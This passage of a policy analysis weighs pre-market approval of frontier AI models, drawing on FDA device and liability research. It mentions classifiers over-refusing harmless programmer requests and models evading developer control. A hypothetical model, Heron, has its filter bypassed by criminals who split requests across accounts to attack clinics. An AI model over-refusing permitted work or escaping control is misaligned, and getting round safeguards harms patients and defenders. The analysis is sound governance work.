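The first company to submit a new kind of product may have to wait while the regulator decides what to require. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the FDA's approval process than the next one, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. By a rough calculation, the delay added at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

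Stern examined medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that review time had little to do with how novel the technology was. Uncertainty about the procedure mattered much more, and reviews became meaningfully shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be the first to enter a new device market, perhaps because they found it harder to afford the delay. If the same happened with AI, a regulator could remove part of the delay by publishing its requirements, without making its tests easier.

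Rogers (*Regulating the Innovators*, 2025) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence, Class II devices usually need only a comparison with a product already on sale, and Class I devices generally need no review. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

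Rogers compared devices that moved to a lower class with similar ones that stayed where they were or moved later.

| | Moved from Class III to II | Moved from Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Innovation | Patents and FDA applications rose by 140 to 315 percent | Patents rose modestly |
| Entry by companies new to medical devices | Rose by 600 percent | Rose by 72 percent |
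| Reports of serious harm | No significant change | Fell significantly |

Small companies with little experience with the FDA increased their innovation most, which is good evidence that the stricter rules had favoured large companies. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the Class I devices fell by 32 percent.

Safety improved after the FDA stopped checking some devices, which Rogers attributes to liability. FDA clearance had given companies some protection from lawsuits, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at larger companies, which could not escape large damages through bankruptcy. This fits Shavell's argument that liability works only on companies that can pay. When the FDA deregulated more devices after the protection from lawsuits was gone, safety did not detectably change.

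In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler raised several doubts about an earlier version of the study. The large percentages start from small numbers, since a device type that moved to Class II gained about 2.3 new products a year on top of the original 0.5. The FDA also began to collect injury reports from more sources during the 1990s, around the time that many devices moved to Class I, so the injury figures from before and after may not be comparable. And the devices the FDA chose to move out of Class III were not typical of that class.

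Rogers agrees that the results apply to improvements in established products, not to radically new ones. The results therefore give little support for releasing a frontier model without review, but they support lighter review once regulators understand how a type of model fails.

### When testing made a product more useful

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. Both regulators required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required proof that a stent worked well, which usually meant a large trial. Stents sold in both markets reached European doctors about ten months earlier, and some never reached the United States.

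| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number a doctor could choose from | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial | 85 percent | 20 percent of those sold only in Europe |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 for those sold only in Europe |

European doctors had more stents to choose from but less information about them. When a stent on sale in Europe was also in an American trial, European doctors' use of it grew and became steadier. Neither change occurred with stents that weren't in American trials. The trials evidently gave doctors information they valued, which helped good products sell.

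From these patterns, Grennan and Town estimated that the best policy would require trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the European rules did. The American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europeans also benefited from the American tests. Stents would have been worth 6.4 percent less to them if the United States had tested as little as Europe. An AI regulator that published its results could help other countries in the same way.

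European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If they had learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could have allowed earlier sales, and the total benefit would have risen by 15 to 18 percent. Good monitoring after an AI model's release might allow a shorter review beforehand, but only if someone can trace an incident to the model that caused it.

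The study cannot show what would happen without safety rules, because both markets had them. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town advise caution in applying the results to other products. Stents suit this kind of testing because researchers can count blocked arteries. Tests of whether a model will help an attacker are less reliable, so the same delay might yield less information.

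Some delay in review produces no information. Europe has since tightened its medical device rules, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that a certificate now takes a median of 19 to 22 months, with a substantial part of that time spent on steps before the technical assessment starts and after it ends. The figures come from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part, so they may exaggerate the wait.

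### What lawsuits did to new products

Moderate liability seems to encourage research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Liability at the average level increased research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent, but very high levels reduced innovation. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to design safer products, but if liability is high enough, it may do better to leave the market. Other differences between the companies may account for part of the result.

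*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a case where liability did serious damage. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products had widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the plastic. Makers of silicone breast implants had similar troubles, and suppliers of both materials began to withdraw from the whole implant business, including products unrelated to the lawsuits, such as heart valves.

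Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 36 percent compared with other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials elsewhere. Galasso and Luo estimated the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract any benefit from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

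Galasso and Luo see a possible parallel with AI, where large companies supply a general-purpose product to many start-ups. Suppose a developer earns 200,000 dollars a year from a medical start-up but could owe 50 million dollars if the start-up's product injured patients. The developer might refuse to serve medical customers. This supports Dean Ball's proposal to protect developers from some claims over what others do with their models. But an AI developer can change how its model answers a patient, whereas DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant.

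Lawsuits against the maker of a product did less lasting damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major case, which lasted about seven years on average, the company being sued was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the type in dispute. It did not cut back on other types or file fewer patents, and its rate of new products recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

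One reason for the slowdown is that, in some American states, a victim's lawyers can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Companies' own lawyers therefore advise them to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case. If an AI developer delayed a better safeguard for this reason, every user would remain exposed. Legislators could prevent this by stopping courts from treating the decision to fix a product promptly as an admission of fault.

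### The evidence on AI so far

The most reliable figures for AI measure delay. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview, the export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and Chinese companies usually wait two to five months to register a public service. These figures do not measure what users lost, since most of them could keep using an older model in the meantime.

Evidence on compliance spending is much weaker. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb costs that would keep a start-up out of the market, but gives no estimate of them. He also blames Europe's technology rules in general for delayed launches and lower investment, again without figures, and does not separate out the effect of the AI Act. The Act does not make developers wait for permission,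 so a company may launch later in Europe to avoid expense or legal uncertainty, or for commercial reasons.

If tests, audits and extra staff cost every developer 25 million dollars a year, regardless of size, they would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 100 million dollars | 25 percent |
| 500 million, where California's main duties begin | 5 percent |
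| 5 billion, where the July FRONTIER Act would have required a verifier | 0.5 percent |
| 50 billion | 0.05 percent |

The thresholds in these laws exempt the companies that the requirements would burden most. Computing is also a much larger obstacle to building a frontier model than paperwork. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of a model at its proposed threshold at more than $150 million, so a $5 million review would have added about 3 percent to the cost. A small business that adapts someone else's model could face a much heavier burden if the regulator treated each adapted version as a new product.

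Large firms already know more than small ones about the White House's secret testing framework, an advantage that does not depend on money. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, have asked the White House to publish it. A company that has read the framework can prepare the right evidence, while its smaller competitors have to guess what is required. Nobody has measured how much this helps, but Stern's results for medical devices suggest that publishing the requirements would save time.

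The effects of over-cautious safeguards are harder to count. Fable 5's new classifier blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. If programmers send such a model 10 million harmless requests a day, each extra percentage point of refusals affects 100,000 of them. A reviewer that tested only for danger would have no reason to object. China's testing standard at least caps refusals at 5 percent of the permitted questions.

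### A 30-day wait and a three-month lead

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If an American developer had a 90-day lead over a competitor that faced no review, how much of that lead a 30-day government review took up would depend on when the review started.

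| When the review starts | Delay to the launch | Share of the lead used |
|---|---|---|
| After the company has finished its own tests | 30 days | One third |
| At the same time as the company's last 20 days of tests | 10 days | One ninth |
| At the same time as the company's last 30 days of tests | None | None |

The June executive order allows the last arrangement, because its 30 days come before the planned release to partners. A serious problem found on day 29 would still delay the launch, but the cause would be the problem rather than the review itself.

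If the company's engineers keep working during each review, every model comes out 30 days later than it would have, so the lead falls from 90 days to 60 and stays there. The lead would keep shrinking only if each review also delayed work on the next model. The competitor may be delayed too if it trains its models on the American model's answers, because it cannot collect those answers until the model is released.

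A wait as long as China's would be far more damaging. A two-month wait would use up two-thirds of the American developer's lead, and a five-month wait would put the developer two months behind.

### How well the critics' arguments hold up

The most emotive argument concerns patients who died waiting for drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The paper cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying an AI model could do even more harm because people use AI throughout the economy.

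The drug's delay is documented, but the conclusion about AI rests on an analogy. Someone waiting for a new model can usually work with the previous one, while a heart patient may have had nothing as good as propranolol. A short delay therefore deprives users only of the new model's advantage over the previous one. That advantage could still matter a great deal to a hospital whose attackers already have a better model than it does.

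Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, warns that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Aircraft review is only an analogy, and GPT-5.6's 13-day wait suggests that it greatly exaggerates the likely delay. But review times can grow. Grabowski and colleagues estimated, from admittedly crude data, that the FDA's average approval time for new drugs rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A legal deadline would give developers some protection, though the FDA has often missed its deadline for generic drugs.

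Castro's argument about foreign competition has better support. A review in Washington cannot stop people from downloading a Chinese model, and Raschka's figure suggests that such a model may soon match the one under review. RANE warns that American limits on release could help Chinese companies win customers abroad. But neither shows that customers have switched because of a review, and even a three-month gap gives defenders some time to repair their systems.

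Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on companies' own caution. He notes that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without a government order, and he expects court cases to show over time which uses of AI cause real injury. The research on liability partly supports him, since moderate liability encouraged research and lawsuits led to safer devices. But Rogers found that liability could replace review mainly for mature, low-risk products made by companies that could pay damages. A frontier model is new, and the worst harm it could do would bankrupt its developer.

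In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Cato Institute), Londoño (2026) dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the present informal process worse in some respects. An established agency must base its decisions on technical grounds and specific risks, while developers dealing with the White House do not know what would make a model safe enough to release. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts limits on the regulators. He bases his account of the uncertainty on what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Stern's study is evidence that clear requirements can shorten a review. Londoño also warns that an AI regulator would come to serve the largest companies or the president's friends, and he bases this mostly on the record of other agencies.

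## How the three layers could be joined in one regime

The table compares the main regimes with two of the bills before Congress.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Before release | Who can stop a model or product | Penalty | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Makers of new drugs | Trials and explicit approval | FDA | Fines or prosecution for unapproved sales | Often the maker, despite approval |
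| China | Providers of generative AI to the public | Company tests, official tests and an accepted filing | CAC | Warnings and suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Developer or provider, if at fault |
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notice, tests and risk reduction | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Developer, if a defect harms individuals |
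| Britain | Developers that cooperate with AISI | Nothing compulsory | No one has a dedicated power | None | Anyone liable under general law |
| US federal practice | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Commerce Department, through export controls | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | Developer, if liable under state law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Published report, plus a safety framework from large developers | No one | Up to 1 million dollars per violation | Developer, if liable under state law |
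| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Published report, plus a safety framework from large developers | Commerce Secretary | Up to 10 million dollars a day for breaking an emergency order | Developer, if liable under state law |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government tests and compliance with federal standards | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties | Developer, for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

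Every compulsory AI regime in the table relies on a document that the developer writes, such as a self-assessment or a safety framework. The regimes differ most in whether the developer must then wait for a reply before launching. Chinese chatbot providers must wait for acceptance, while developers in Europe and California do not have to wait.

The three layers are also poorly connected. Europe does the most to link them, since an official recall can help a victim prove that a product was defective, but in California victims may never see a developer's incident report.

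Curl and Rozenshtein think an effective regime will probably need both prevention and response. Developers usually pass the cost of tests on to customers, while many victims never recover their losses because each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Which models to review

A regulator can choose which models to cover by the computing power used in training, by their abilities or by the size of the company. A developer knows the computing power before training starts, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but they can be run only once the model exists. Company size indicates how much paperwork a developer can handle but doesn't show what its model can do.

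A regime could use all three in turn. Every developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold, would have to run a short set of government tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Only models that scored above a published mark would need a full review. A model trained with half of California's threshold would need one if it could hack into hospitals, while a much larger model that was good only at translation would not. Company size could determine who paid, so that a start-up with a dangerous model would receive a subsidy instead of an exemption.

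### The deadline and the evidence

Suppose the regulator has 30 days to decide on a complete application. If it misses the deadline, the law could allow the model's release, as American drug law did for new drugs before 1962, or keep it off the market. Allowing release puts the risk of a slow regulator on the public, while blocking it puts the burden of delay on the developer and its customers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the strength of a review depends on whether CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. If five developers each submitted six models a year and each team of testers could review 12, two teams would review 24 of the 30. The other six would either be released without review or join a queue that grew every year.

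A sensible compromise is to treat the regulator's silence at the end of the review period as approval for models hosted on the developer's own servers, because the regulator can still restrict those models later. The regulator could also extend a review once, by 15 days, if it gave written reasons.

The regulator must also decide how precisely to specify the evidence. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can handle some uncertainty.

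The second assumption looks weaker after June 2026. Dean Ball complained, in a piece published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that even the administration did not seem to know which precautions would satisfy it. Congress could reduce this problem by setting out the procedure in detail from the start, including what an application must contain, while leaving the regulator to judge whether a safeguard was good enough.

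An application might include the developer's test results, every known way to bypass the safeguards, the intended users, the expected benefits and a comparison with models already on sale. The regulator would repeat some of the tests.

Government staff would be the better choice for this work at first. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Anthropic's draft bill would instead let private evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

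### Updates and use inside the company

A full review of every update would be wasteful, but a developer could turn an approved model into a very different one through a series of small updates. Suppose an update needs a new review if it raises the model's score on the government's hacking test by five points. Six updates of four points each would raise the score by 24 points without any review. The regulator should therefore compare each update with the last version it examined, not with the previous version.

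New tools or weaker safeguards should also lead to a review, since either can make a model more dangerous without raising its score. Developers could release urgent safety fixes immediately, with notice to the regulator.

Under Ball's draft statute, anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) counts as the developer of the new version. This settles who must apply, but it would also include a clinic that trained a small model on its own notes. The duty to apply should therefore still depend on the short tests.

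Review before public launch would miss accidents during internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The developer could run the short tests before its staff used a model widely, then send the regulator the results and a plan for containing the model. The developer would not have to wait for permission, but the regulator could order tighter containment. This arrangement is weaker than the SAFE AI Act's government tests before internal use, but it would slow research less.

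### Orders that match the danger

Once people are using a model, the regulator needs more than one possible response. The House bill for an AI kill switch would allow officials to restrict a model as well as shut it down, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A full set of orders might look like this:

| Order | What the regulator must show |
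|---|---|
| Strengthen a safeguard | The safeguard fails in repeated tests |
| Limit a dangerous ability to approved users | The failure gives attackers significant help that they could not easily get elsewhere |
| Suspend the model | Serious harm is likely before the developer can fix the problem |
| Withdraw the model | The developer has failed to fix it, or no adequate fix exists |

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, officials could have ordered a stronger safeguard but not a suspension. An order restricting a capability to approved users would also need a public way to apply for approval. The organisations with early access to GPT-5.6 were on a secret list that nobody could apply to join, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

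Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. That bar might suit an order to withdraw a model permanently, but it is too high for an order to repair a filter.

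### Who has to go to court

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before a court reviewed the case, and a developer would normally have to wait for a final order before challenging the evidence in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would give no special weight to the department's views and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

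As a compromise between the two approaches, an order that took a model or an ability away from users would apply immediately but lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. The regulator would have to give the developer written reasons and a condition for lifting the order. The judge, who could hear classified evidence in private, would weigh the harm of extending the order against the harm of letting it lapse. Under this rule, a judge would have examined the evidence against Fable 5 while the model was still offline.

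### A separate decision on open weights

Ball's draft statute distinguishes between ways of distributing a model, including publishing its weights and running it on a company's servers. A regulator could use the same distinction to approve one and refuse the other.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers should examine the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. Silence from the regulator should not count as approval. The developer might also have to run the model on its own servers for three months first, so that any problems would appear while it could still switch the model off.

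Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind the frontier and concludes that any ban only delays the problem. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. But a national rule would not stop foreign developers from publishing comparable weights, and researchers and small companies at home would lose a domestic model. The stricter test should therefore cover only models that score high on the tests for dangerous abilities, and the regulator should drop the stricter test once equivalent weights are public.

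### Whether approval should protect a developer in court

Approval could protect a developer completely from lawsuits, as it often does for makers of high-risk medical devices, or it could give no protection. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to be liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, so that their other duties have force. It acknowledges that someone still has to turn that principle into a workable standard.

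A limited form of protection would be easier to defend. A court could presume that an approved developer took reasonable care over any danger the regulator examined, but let the victim prove otherwise. The presumption would not cover warnings that arrived after the review. It would encourage developers to submit more evidence, because a more thorough review would protect them against more claims.

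Concealment should remove this protection, and probably lead to a fine as well. Suppose hiding a bad test result saves a developer 50 million dollars by avoiding a delay. If the developer has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and losing the protection would cost it 200 million, the expected cost of hiding the result is 40 million, so the developer still gains by hiding it. A fine of 100 million would raise the expected cost to 60 million, which is more than the developer would save. The rule should apply only to information that the developer knew about and that could have changed the decision. Otherwise, an honest company could be penalized for a trivial omission.

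Congress would also have to specify who decides whether a developer concealed something. Michigan used to protect makers of FDA-approved drugs from most product lawsuits unless they had withheld or misrepresented information to the agency. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims that a company had deceived the FDA, because it considered policing such deception the agency's job. Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether a Michigan jury could decide that a drug maker had deceived the FDA, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. A federal AI law could assign this decision to either the regulator or the court hearing the victim's case.

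Incidents should change the next review. If a model breaks into no outside systems in 1,000 test tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At a million similar tasks a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 break-ins a day. Reports from actual use can narrow this range with far less effort than further tests, if someone notices and reports the incidents. The regulator could then add tests based on each serious incident to the reviews of every developer's models, and shorten reviews of risks that rarely caused trouble.

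### What American law would allow

Only Congress could create this regime. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the major questions doctrine requires a new law. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a general provision on pollution to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

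A law that told CAISI to "promote AI safety" would therefore be a poor basis for refusing a release. Congress would need to state that the agency can refuse or withdraw a model, which dangers justify doing so, and that the agency can change the thresholds. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which makes precise wording more important.

Updating the rules quickly enough may be harder. Mark and Scher consider the constraints on agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because AI changes faster than agencies can normally write rules. Congress could put the basic procedure in the law and let the regulator update its tests without a full rulemaking each time.

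The free speech objection is that requiring approval would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts nearly always reject such bans. Whether the objection applies to AI depends partly on what counts as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court treated the program's source code as speech, but an appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code, and the litigation left no binding precedent.

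Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which instruct a machine. They think it probably also protects text that people use a model to produce. A critic could answer that a court cannot easily separate the weights from the text, because a language model's function is to produce expression. This objection is stronger for a model than for an aircraft, because limiting access to a model also limits a tool that people use to write.

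Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval requirement as an administrative restraint if it has proper procedures. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law. The Court said that a film censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and that a judge must then rule promptly. The ten-day limit on orders follows the same approach, and a refusal before release should also go to a judge quickly. The most vulnerable part of the regime would be treating the regulator's silence as a refusal of permission to publish weights, so a developer should be able to challenge that silence in court as well.

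Limiting reviews to specific dangers would also help, since a regulator that judged a model's political answers would find its decisions much harder to defend. Classifying AI research as secret would face a stricter test than requiring approval, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher see little risk from the constitutional right to fair procedure, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, an approved developer might be entitled to keep its model on sale, so the regulator would owe it a fuller procedure before withdrawing approval than before first deciding whether to grant it.

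### One model, two dangers

Suppose an American developer has trained Heron, a model that scores above the threshold on the short hacking test. In March, the developer sends the regulator the results and a containment plan and lets its staff use the model. On 1 April, it applies to release Heron on its own servers.

On 13 April, government testers find that 12 of their 100 attempts get past Heron's safeguards and produce a working attack on software that many hospitals use. Weaker models cannot produce the attack. The regulator tells the developer in writing and warns the software's maker so it can fix the flaw. The developer trains a better filter, and the regulator extends the deadline from 1 May to 16 May to allow time to test it.

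The testers make 300 new attempts, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, so the regulator also requires the developer to suspend accounts that keep trying. The regulator approves Heron on 14 May. Nobody has been hurt, so there are no grounds for a lawsuit.

In August, criminals get past the new filter by splitting a request among several accounts. They attack three clinics and do $40 million of damage. The developer learns of this on 3 August and reports it within 72 hours. On 7 August, the regulator reproduces the technique and orders the developer to limit Heron's hacking abilities to approved defenders. Everyone else can keep using the model for other work. A judge extends the order on 15 August, and the regulator lifts it on 28 August, after a new filter passes its tests.

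When the clinics sue, the court initially presumes that the developer took reasonable care, because the regulator had examined the safeguards against hacking. Then the clinics obtain a message from March in which the developer's staff described the same technique, which the company had left out of its application. The developer loses the presumption and faces a fine. The clinics still have to show that Heron made a difference to the attack, and the criminals' conversations with the model may prove it.

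If the staff had not known, the clinics would have a weaker case about the pre-release tests, though they could still argue that the developer reacted too slowly in August. Either way, the next review of every developer's model would include tests with requests split among several accounts.

### What supporters and opponents would change

Supporters and opponents of pre-market approval could both use much of this regime, but they would set it up differently.

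| Choice | Likely supporter of approval | Likely opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Models to review | Any that might be dangerous, including smaller ones | None, or only those with severe, demonstrated dangers |
| Missed deadline | The model stays off the market | The developer may release it |
| Safety standard | The government sets it | The developer sets and publishes it |
| Internal use | Tests before staff use the model | Reports after serious incidents |
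| Emergency order | The regulator acts first | A judge decides first |
| Open weights | Separate approval | The same rules as for other models |

Supporters and opponents of review before release are less predictable on lawsuits. A supporter might offer developers some protection from lawsuits to encourage full disclosure, or refuse it because reviewers miss things. Some opponents would rely on the courts instead of review, while others, including Ball, would also protect developers from many claims over misuse.

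Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups argued in their letter to the Senate that companies had lost the right to set their own safety rules. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, neither of which necessarily requires approval of each model. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), stresses that waiting is costly because a developer earns most from a model in its first few months, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces the income that pays for its data centres.

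An opponent of review before release would have let Heron launch on 1 April. Customers would have had it six weeks earlier, but criminals would have too, and each time they tried to get an attack on hospital software from it, they would have had a 12 percent chance of succeeding. The opponent could fairly reply that the review missed the technique that hurt the clinics. Regulators could help settle the argument by publishing how often their reviews found a serious flaw that the developer had missed, and how long each review delayed the release.
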